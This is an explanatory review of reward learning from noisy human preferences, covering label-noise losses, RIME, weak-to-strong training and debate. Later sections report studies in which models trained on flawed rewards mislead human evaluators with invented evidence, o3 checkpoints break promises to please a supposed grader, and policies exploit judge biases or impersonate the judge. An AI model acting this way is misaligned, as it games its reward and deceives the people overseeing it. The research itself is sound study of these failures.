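Developers usually learn a reward from human comparisons by fitting scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, people choose almost at random between two similar answers but rarely make careless mistakes when one is clearly better. Changing the training loss to allow for random mistakes, or filtering out suspicious comparisons, often helps in experiments. Both approaches are less reliable when the mistakes depend on what people are comparing.

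### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each answer a score r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts the gap in reward between two answers into the probability that a person chooses the better one. This probability is 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 98.2% at 4.

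To fit a reward model, developers adjust a network's scores to minimise the average of

L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ)

where Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. When a pair has only one label, the network has to rely on what it learns from similar pairs.

The model therefore allows for people who choose differently between nearly equal answers, but not for carelessness. Someone who guesses on a fifth of all pairs will get a tenth of even the clearest pairs wrong, while the model predicts only 1.8% wrong choices at a reward gap of 4.

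Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It takes an answer's score to be

β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of the answer)

where β is the size of the KL penalty. Training then raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of trying out new answers, so it isn't strictly reinforcement learning, but wrong labels affect its loss in the same way.

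### How often people agree

People often disagree about which answer is better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers agreed with annotators 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic. In Wu's own study, 50 online participants matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement was higher in *TaP* (2025), where human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs.

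People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, but with only 75 comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

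If every pair had one right answer and people erred independently at the same rate, 80% agreement would mean that each person was wrong on 11% of pairs, and 63% would mean 25%. But many disagreements aren't errors. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which annotators clearly disagreed on 39% and 24% of pairs, and examined samples of these disagreements by hand. Different preferences about answer length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, and unclear requests contributed to about a fifth in each. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators might miss, contributed to only 14% and 24%.

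Bradley–Terry reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even when Zhang and colleagues trained them on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

High agreement in a published dataset can also be misleading, because ratings that disagreed may have been removed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers used up to five annotators per answer and kept the three ratings that agreed most. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, also removed pairs with large disagreements and reached 0.890.

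Stricter recruitment may explain some of that figure, but this kind of filtering raises agreement even if it removes no errors. When five people choose between two options, at least three always agree, so five people guessing at random would appear to agree perfectly after filtering. The effect is weaker on the finer rating scales in these datasets.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal errors either. On a fifth of trials, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected and told them it was the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some wrote explanations praising the rejected answer.

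### The effect of one wrong label

How strongly a label changes the scores depends on the size of the loss's slope, which is 1 − σ(Δ) for the ordinary loss. Suppose a reward model correctly scores answer A 4 points above answer B. A correct label gives Δ = 4 and a slope of only 0.018, because the scores already match it. A wrong label gives Δ = −4 and a slope of 0.982 in the opposite direction, enough to cancel about 55 correct labels.

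When 10% of labels are flipped at random, the share favouring A falls from 98.2% to 88.6%, which shrinks the best-fitting reward gap from 4 to 2.05. A true gap of 1 shrinks only to 0.78. Random flips thus compress large gaps the most, but they keep the answers in the same order as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

### Losses that allow for flipped labels

Three common losses include an assumed flip rate ε. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare them for DPO, and the same formulas work for reward models:

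- **Label smoothing**, called conservative DPO when applied to DPO: (1 − ε)L(Δ) + εL(−Δ)
- **The unbiased loss**, called robust DPO: [(1 − ε)L(Δ) − εL(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)
- **The flip-aware likelihood:** −log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)]

The table shows their effects when the true gap is 4 and ε = 0.1 is the correct flip rate. A negative pull means the label moves the scores away from the preference it records. The last column assumes enough labels for random errors to average out.

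| Loss | Pull of a wrong label | Pull of a correct label | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.88 | −0.08 | 1.44 |
| Unbiased | 1.11 | 0.14 | 4.00 |
| Flip-aware | 0.12 | 0.02 | 4.00 |

Label smoothing makes the gap even smaller, because it has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. It can stop a model from becoming overconfident on a small dataset, but it doesn't correct the errors.

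The unbiased loss applies the correction for noisy rewards described earlier, and 1 − 2ε is the J of a labeller who makes both kinds of mistakes equally often. The loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the pull of every label, wrong or correct, and more of the labels are correct. This extra pull remains however well the model already fits a label, so a network that can memorise individual pairs may keep learning the wrong labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at a 10% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

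The flip-aware likelihood instead treats a label that strongly contradicts the model as a probable mistake. With ε = 0.1, the size of the log-likelihood's gradient with respect to Δ peaks at 0.5 when Δ = −1.1 and falls to 0.003 at Δ = −8. The drawback is that correct labels also have little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, present their loss as a new one:

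−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε)

But this differs from the flip-aware likelihood only by a constant, so training with either gives the same result. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had set that likelihood aside as biased because its average value on noisy labels differs from the ordinary loss on clean ones. It still reaches its minimum at the true gap, and with enough data, that is what matters for training.

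Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, but they assume that everyone would prefer the same answer if nobody made mistakes. Under Bradley–Terry, overestimating it exaggerates close preferences. If 73% of people prefer A and nobody makes errors, the true reward gap is 1. Assuming a flip rate of 20% would double the gap to about 2, and assuming 30% would send it towards infinity. The flip rate can't be determined from a single pair, because an 80% majority could come from a modest preference without errors or a unanimous preference with 20% errors.

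### Experiments on language models

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped the labels on 40% of 10,000 comparisons, then used them to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. After 1,000 updates, the average score from a sentiment classifier was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the unbiased loss raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94. The test was favourable because the flips were random and the goal was simple.

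Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on real preference data. They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 20 answers from the starting model. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on HH-RLHF with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. Each figure is the percentage of picked answers that GPT-5 preferred to those of the starting model.

| Loss | Reward model, 0% | 20% | 40% | DPO, 0% | 20% | 40% |
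|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Label smoothing | 80.7 | 76.1 | 70.1 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
| Unbiased | 79.9 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| Flip-aware | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |

Label smoothing made little difference, as expected from the calculation. The other two losses helped DPO much more than reward models, although the flip-aware loss raised the reward model's result from 69.1% to 77.5% on a summarisation dataset with 40% of the preferences flipped. Flip-aware DPO did better than ordinary DPO even when no flips were added. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors already in the dataset, but the loss may also reduce overfitting. Picking the best of 20 answers is a less demanding test of a reward model than training a policy to maximise its score.

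Reward models often still rank answers fairly well when their training labels contain random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 0.843 to 0.757. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at 16% flips for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. This matches the calculation, in which flips shrink gaps without changing the order. Smaller gaps still matter under a KL penalty, because halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

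Random errors in the labels can also leave systematic errors in the reward model. With half of them flipped, the labels carried no information, but Wu's smaller model still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels. A policy could exploit this preference for length even though nobody had expressed it.

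### Differences between annotators

Using one flip rate for everyone wastes information if some annotators are more careful than others. A common remedy gives each annotator j a reliability bⱼ:

P(annotator j prefers A) = σ(bⱼ × (r_A − r_B))

At a gap of 2, an annotator with reliability b = 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with b = 0.25 does so 62% of the time. At b = 0 the choices are random. An annotator with a low but positive b still makes few mistakes when the gap is large enough, whereas a flip rate implies the same share of mistakes at every gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that a single number per annotator stays the same in every context. It can't represent someone who judges code well and poetry badly.

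*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, much as Dawid and Skene did, then gives more weight to comparisons with reliable support. The method needs several labels per pair and assumes that each pair has one true preference. If annotators have different tastes, it may treat minority tastes as unreliability.

### Simulated teachers for robot control

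Researchers also use comparisons to train simulated robots. A teacher watches two short clips and picks the better one, the system updates its reward model, and the policy trains on the new reward before the next round of comparisons. Errors can accumulate because the policy's behaviour determines which clips the teacher sees next.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with simulated teachers, so that researchers could test many algorithms without hiring people. The perfect teacher always prefers the clip with more true reward. Five others depart from this in one way each:

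- **Stochastic:** chooses according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities.
- **Mistaken:** reverses 10% of its choices.
- **Skipping:** declines to compare two poor clips.
- **Equal:** calls similar clips equally good.
- **Myopic:** gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, which did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and equal teachers but often poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. On a difficult walking task, skipping a comparison or calling it a tie was more useful than always choosing a winner, so letting people decline to answer may be better than forcing a choice.

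### Filtering and relabelling with RIME

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters suspicious labels while the robot learns. It calculates each label's loss, −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the teacher's choice. It keeps labels with a loss below a lower threshold, reverses those above an upper threshold and drops those in between.

The upper threshold is about 6.9, so RIME reverses a label only if the reward model gives it a probability below 0.1%. The lower threshold changes during training. If it were 3, RIME would keep labels with a probability above 5% and drop those between 0.1% and 5%. RIME sets the lower threshold higher early in training and when losses vary widely, because a new kind of behaviour can make correct labels look unlikely.

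The filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start. Before any comparisons, RIME pre-trains the policy with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations and trains the reward model to predict that bonus. This warm start also keeps the policy from losing what it learned in pre-training when the comparisons begin.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with 30% of the labels reversed at random. They built it on PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. The first two columns give the average true reward, and the last two give success rates in percent.

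| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0 | 8.6 |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
| PEBBLE, dropping labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74.1 | 37.6 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0 | 58.5 |

Label smoothing again did little. Dropping the labels with the highest loss came close to RIME on two tasks, but its limit of 30% matched the true error rate, which developers wouldn't normally know. More feedback also helps. In a separate test with 30% errors, doubling the comparisons raised RIME's score on Walker from 493 to 741.

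RIME also worked with comparisons from inexperienced people. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices contradicted a reward function written by experts, but with 100 comparisons, the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed one trained with PEBBLE. Some of those contradictions may have come from different opinions about what makes a good backflip.

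### Errors that depend on the behaviour

People make mistakes more often on some comparisons than on others, for example when two clips look alike. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that most methods for handling noisy labels assume uniform error rates.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with several simulated teachers whose errors depend on the clips they compare. The table gives the average true reward over five runs when 30% of the labels were wrong.

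| Pairs the teacher gets wrong | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs with both properties | 369 | 295 | 156 |

On Cheetah and Quadruped, all three error patterns did more harm than random errors, but on Walker none did. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations between 83 and 228. At a 40% error rate, the agent learned almost nothing on Cheetah when the errors fell on the pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain, scoring 2 compared with 309 for random errors.

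RIME's filter can't detect these errors because it flags labels to which the reward model assigns a low probability. If the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being better, either label has a loss of 0.69, which is far too low for the filter to flag. RIME therefore keeps the wrong labels and trains the reward model on them.

Methods without explicit denoising often did better than RIME. Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE and two related methods, SURF and RUNE. RIME came first in 6% of the comparisons on Cheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so only the Cheetah result is clear evidence against RIME. RUNE tended to be the most stable method on Cheetah, while SURF, which adds labels predicted by its own reward model, often did worst.

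Wu found a similar pattern in language reward models. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This seems to contradict the finding that one wrong label on a clear pair strongly affects the learned reward. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs, because it already ranks the clear ones confidently.

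Both experiments made the labels worse than ordinary human confusion would. A person who can't tell two answers apart will guess and be right about half the time, which Bradley–Terry already allows for. Wu reversed the labels on all the closest pairs, and Li and colleagues' teacher reversed them on all the pairs the model was least sure about, so those labels were consistently misleading.

Mistakes in comparing a pair can do little harm when the two options are similar. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to teach a policy to balance a pole on a cart. The model was wrong on 45.8% of pairs, mostly ones with similar images, but the policy still scored −201. With the same share of random errors, it scored −2,237. On a harder football task, three such models were wrong on 30% to 46% of pairs, and none could teach the policy to score goals.

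Errors tied to an irrelevant feature are harder to correct because they can change which qualities the reward model scores highly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested such errors in simulated data and gave less weight to suspicious pairs. This worked better than every other method tested, but it reduced the error in the direction of the learned preference only from 0.591 with ordinary DPO to 0.566. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) made labels favour shorter answers. It found that a method without an explicit model of label errors ranked answers more accurately than methods designed for noisy labels.

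## Which methods carry over to human feedback, and where do they fail?

The methods for cleaning noisy labels and rewards all partly carry over to human feedback. They handle careless errors well, but most miss errors that many people share, such as favouring long or confident answers. Expert checks can expose these shared errors if the experts can still tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, researchers have tried using what a strong model has already learned, or having a second model criticise each answer before a judge sees it.

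### The methods compared

| Method | What holds for human judges | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several people's labels | Some people are more careful than others, and several can judge the same pair | People share biases, and a pair may have no single right answer |
| Correcting for known error rates | Some mistakes are slips unrelated to the answers | Error rates differ between pairs and change as the policy changes |
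| Filtering out suspicious labels | A slip on a clear pair contradicts the labels on similar pairs | Shared mistakes look normal, and minority views look like mistakes |
| Trusted labels and audits | Experts with more time catch mistakes that hurried people miss | Experts have blind spots too, and may be unable to judge a stronger model |

Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers. On 80% of the pairs, each annotator picks the better answer nine times out of ten. On the other 20%, the worse answer is longer and sounds more confident, and each annotator picks the better one only a fifth of the time. Each annotator is then right on 76% of all pairs.

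If the errors were independent, a majority vote of three annotators would be right 85% of the time. Here it is right only about 80% of the time, however many annotators vote. Voting removes the random errors, so nearly all the remaining ones favour long, confident answers, and a policy can learn that pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that two studies on combining correlated model judges reached different conclusions about how much it helps, and that neither tested the combined votes as a reward in reinforcement learning.

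Correcting for the average error rate makes the problem worse in this example. On the pairs with a long but worse answer, 80% of the votes favour the wrong answer. Assuming a 24% error rate on every pair gives a corrected share of (0.80 − 0.24) / (1 − 2 × 0.24), or 108%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so training keeps widening the score gap in favour of the wrong answer.

Filtering out the labels with the highest loss fails in a similar way when annotators favor longer responses. Once the reward model has learned this bias, a wrong label on a pair where the longer response is worse has a loss of 0.22, while a correct label has a loss of 1.61. The filter therefore removes the correct labels on these pairs.

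Trusted labels work better. If an expert checks 100 random pairs, about 20 will be misleading, and a single annotator will have mislabeled about 16 of them. That is enough to reveal the bias, provided the expert doesn't share it. The checks also have to continue during training, as audits of a verifier do.

### People approve of answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. They tested whether training on human approval makes this worse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its choice. Its reward came from a second model, trained either on people's judgements of such arguments or on general chat preferences. They trained another model to write programs and rewarded it when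 a program passed its two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. In all three experiments, they approved more answers after training, but correctness barely changed. The table gives the evaluators' error rates in percent. It counts false positives only on tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

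| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | All errors, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two options. The evaluators spent at least as long on the later answers, so less effort doesn't explain the change. After training, the first model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The second wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Models trained on a correct reward did improve and misled people much less, so the reward seems to be the problem.

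Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and especially prone to exploitation. They fixed the bugs in one experiment and found no support for the original claim, though in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* they describe their evidence as "not comprehensive". The original experiments still show that answers tuned to a flawed reward can fool careful people, but they are weak evidence about how often standard training produces such answers.

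### Models that side with their grader

A policy may also learn to predict what its grader will reward and act on that prediction. This is hard to detect, because such a policy behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

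The researchers applied this to checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. During training, the model also came to follow the grader's supposed style preferences more closely, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Its choices between users' and developers' wishes changed comparatively little. Another model, trained to cheat on tests, became more sensitive to the grader's preferences, with the average shift rising from 33 to 86 points.

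These graders were automated, so the results don't show that deployed assistants second-guess human raters. But the copies changed their behaviour after training on documents about the grader, without being rewarded for it. A model trained on text about people's weakness for flattery or long answers might likewise exploit that weakness before any rater has rewarded it for doing so.

### Optimization magnifies small errors

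Even an unbiased reward model overrates the answers it scores highest. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true quality only 2 points above average. Optimizing a policy more strongly for high scores makes this overestimate larger.

In this simple case, true quality still rises with the score, but in practice it can fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured this effect, called overoptimization. If training moves the model too far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the reward model's score keeps rising while true performance declines.

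A KL penalty is the usual defence against a policy exploiting errors in its reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this defence can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential function.

The proof uses the fact that a policy can make a rare event slightly less rare while adding little KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the starting model has a chance of 1/t² of writing an answer whose score is too high by t. A policy can raise this chance to 10/t, which adds about 10 to its average reward. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with the divergence required when the starting chance is e⁻ᵗ, a light-tailed case.

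| Starting chance | Size of the error, t | New chance | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.08 |
| 1/t² | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.00015 |
| e⁻ᵗ | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| e⁻ᵗ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

In the second row, the policy behaves like the starting model 99.999% of the time. It is no more useful than before, but its reward is much higher and the penalty is almost zero. With light tails, the same gain always incurs a penalty of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

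Two reward models showed little sign of heavy tails when tested. A search for texts that one of the models would overrate also found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best such text in 1% of its answers would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13.

The theorem therefore describes a possible failure more than a common one. It shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but not that training finds them. Rewards with an upper limit, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, also can't have heavy tails. But light tails don't guarantee success, because errors are rarely independent of quality. Training collapsed with the verifier that accepted any answer containing "python", even though its maximum reward was 1.

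### Ensembles, regularization and hardened judges

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. If half of the error variance is shared, averaging ten models removes only 45% of the total, and adding more can never remove more than half. Moya and colleagues list combined reward models and limits on optimization among existing defences, and note that both can leave a verifier's errors in place because they depend on assumptions about what is correct.

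Recent evidence on other defences is also limited. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested noise-robust regularization only on randomly corrupted labels, and how well it worked depended on the model. The evidence is stronger for retraining a judge on the tricks that fool it. In one study they describe, this cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 over ten runs and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

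Policies don't exploit every bias, at least not quickly. In another study in their survey, researchers planted eight biases in model judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 updates and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. This suggests that a bias toward thorough-looking answers may be more dangerous than one toward an unusual word, because a policy learning to write good answers will produce thorough-looking ones anyway.

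### When disagreement isn't error

Suppose 60% of users want short answers to a certain kind of question and 40% want detailed ones. Neither group is mistaken, but a Bradley–Terry reward model learns only a reward gap of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of short answers. It would learn the same gap if every user were nearly indifferent and chose the short answer 60% of the time.

Training can then turn this modest gap into a policy that almost always writes short answers. If the starting model writes each kind of answer half the time, a policy trained with a KL penalty of β = 1 will write short answers 60% of the time, which matches the split among users. With β = 0.1, it will write them 98% of the time. A loss designed for a 40% error rate would go further and count every vote for a detailed answer as an error.

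Developers could preserve information about disagreement by learning a separate reward for each group or by training the reward model to predict how opinions divide. The policy could then ask users what they want and adapt to their answers. This matters because differences in taste are common. *Diverging Preferences* found that different preferences about length contributed to more disagreements than mistakes in the answers did.

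Personal tastes are also the hardest part of human feedback to replace. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pre-trained model label its own training data. Their algorithm searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. When the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers, training on these labels worked better than training on single human judgements. The answer key was the majority view of four people, so the model had recovered a widely shared standard. But when the researchers invented a person who preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Averaging human labels can therefore discard personal tastes, which a model can't supply for itself.

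Some disagreements between people are noise, which a separate reward for each person would preserve. One way to tell noise from differences in taste is to ask the same people again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people repeated 68% of their choices. Two different people with the same tastes and the same amount of noise would also agree on 68% of those pairs, so only agreement below 68% would point to differences in taste.

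Improving the question removes other disagreements, as it did when Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one task. If an answer contains a factual error, treating approval of it as a matter of taste would leave the mistake uncorrected. Modelling disagreement also takes more data, because a single label per pair isn't enough to distinguish groups with different preferences. A reward fitted to each user may teach a policy to tell people what they want to hear. And when everyone has to share one policy, developers still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

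The case for modelling disagreement between annotators is strongest for style and values, where several answers can be right, and weakest for facts. Developers can decide later whether to model it only if they keep the individual votes and the annotators' identities, rather than just the majority labels.

### Judges weaker than the learner

Trusted labels require someone who can recognise a good answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when nobody can, using a small model in place of the human judge. They trained large models from the GPT-4 family on a small model's labels. They hoped that the labels would bring out what the large model already knew, so that it would do better than its teacher. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

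gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same large model reaches when trained on correct labels. With a teacher at 60% accuracy, a student at 65% and a ceiling of 80%, the student has recovered 25% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

| Task | Plain training on weak labels | With the best improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, for the largest student and smallest teacher |
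| Chess puzzles | From near 0 to above 40% | Higher when models of intermediate size pass labels up the chain |
| Predicting human preferences for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | About 30–40% |

The improvement on language tasks came from a loss that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. The result for human preferences, which matters most for reward models, was the weakest. Even the 30–40% figure depended on using true labels to decide when to stop training.

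Burns and colleagues leave open why preferences did worse, but their results give some clues. Students with much weaker teachers began to copy the teacher's mistakes before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 percentage points to the gap recovered for preferences, compared with 15 for the language tasks, so copying can't explain the worse result. First training the student to write the answers in the preference data, without using the preference labels, added another 10 to 20 points. This fits the idea that the model represents human preferences less clearly before it is trained on them.

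*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) theoretically supports two of these limits, since its bounds depend on the weak model's errors and on how much the student overfits to them.

### Later work on weak teachers

Progress since then has been large on some benchmarks but fragile elsewhere. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods for learning chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%.

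One of the agents' methods resembles Dawid–Skene but allows for patterned errors by estimating how the weak model's error rates vary with features of each example, such as the model's confidence. It then combines the weak label with the strong model's own prediction, trains the student on the result and repeats the process. This recovered 78% of the gap, but when the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see how well they scored against the true labels, an advantage that developers without trusted labels would lack.

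Another weakness is that a student model's advantage over its teacher can shrink or reverse on new datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters (the students) on labels from much smaller ones (the teachers), then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on but by only 0.52 on another. Penalising changes to the student's internal representations often improved transfer, but one student trained this way was still 2.61 points worse than its teacher on a new dataset, despite beating it on the original one.

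Their results also show that the share of the gap recovered can be a poor measure for reward models. One method recovered 1,537% of the gap and another −1,315%. This happens when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

The self-labelling method described above uses no weak teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Another reward model gave these scores, so they might not reveal a bias that model shared with the assistant.

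### Debate as a source of reward

Another approach is to help the weak judge through debate. One model answers a question, another argues against the answer, and the judge decides after reading both. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that, with enough rounds, a judge could in principle certify answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But this does not yet provide a way to train a model to find correct answers, so the paper argues that research should focus on learning.

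In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model being trained played both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results and to train a comparison model.

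| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7 |
| Answer key | 77.3 |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but that is only two percentage points. Its greater benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Stable accuracy matters for tasks without an answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

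The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. With a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. A critic trained separately to convince the judge of the truth improved slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions.

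Other studies of debate have had less success. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which debate raised accuracy but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. They also review earlier tests with human judges. Short debates between people didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy, while a later study found a benefit when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

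Mathematics also suits debate unusually well, because a critic can point to a wrong step and a judge can check it. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be harder to resist on questions without an objective answer. If two people want different things from the same answer, a critic can point out the conflict, but the judge must still decide whose preference to reward.
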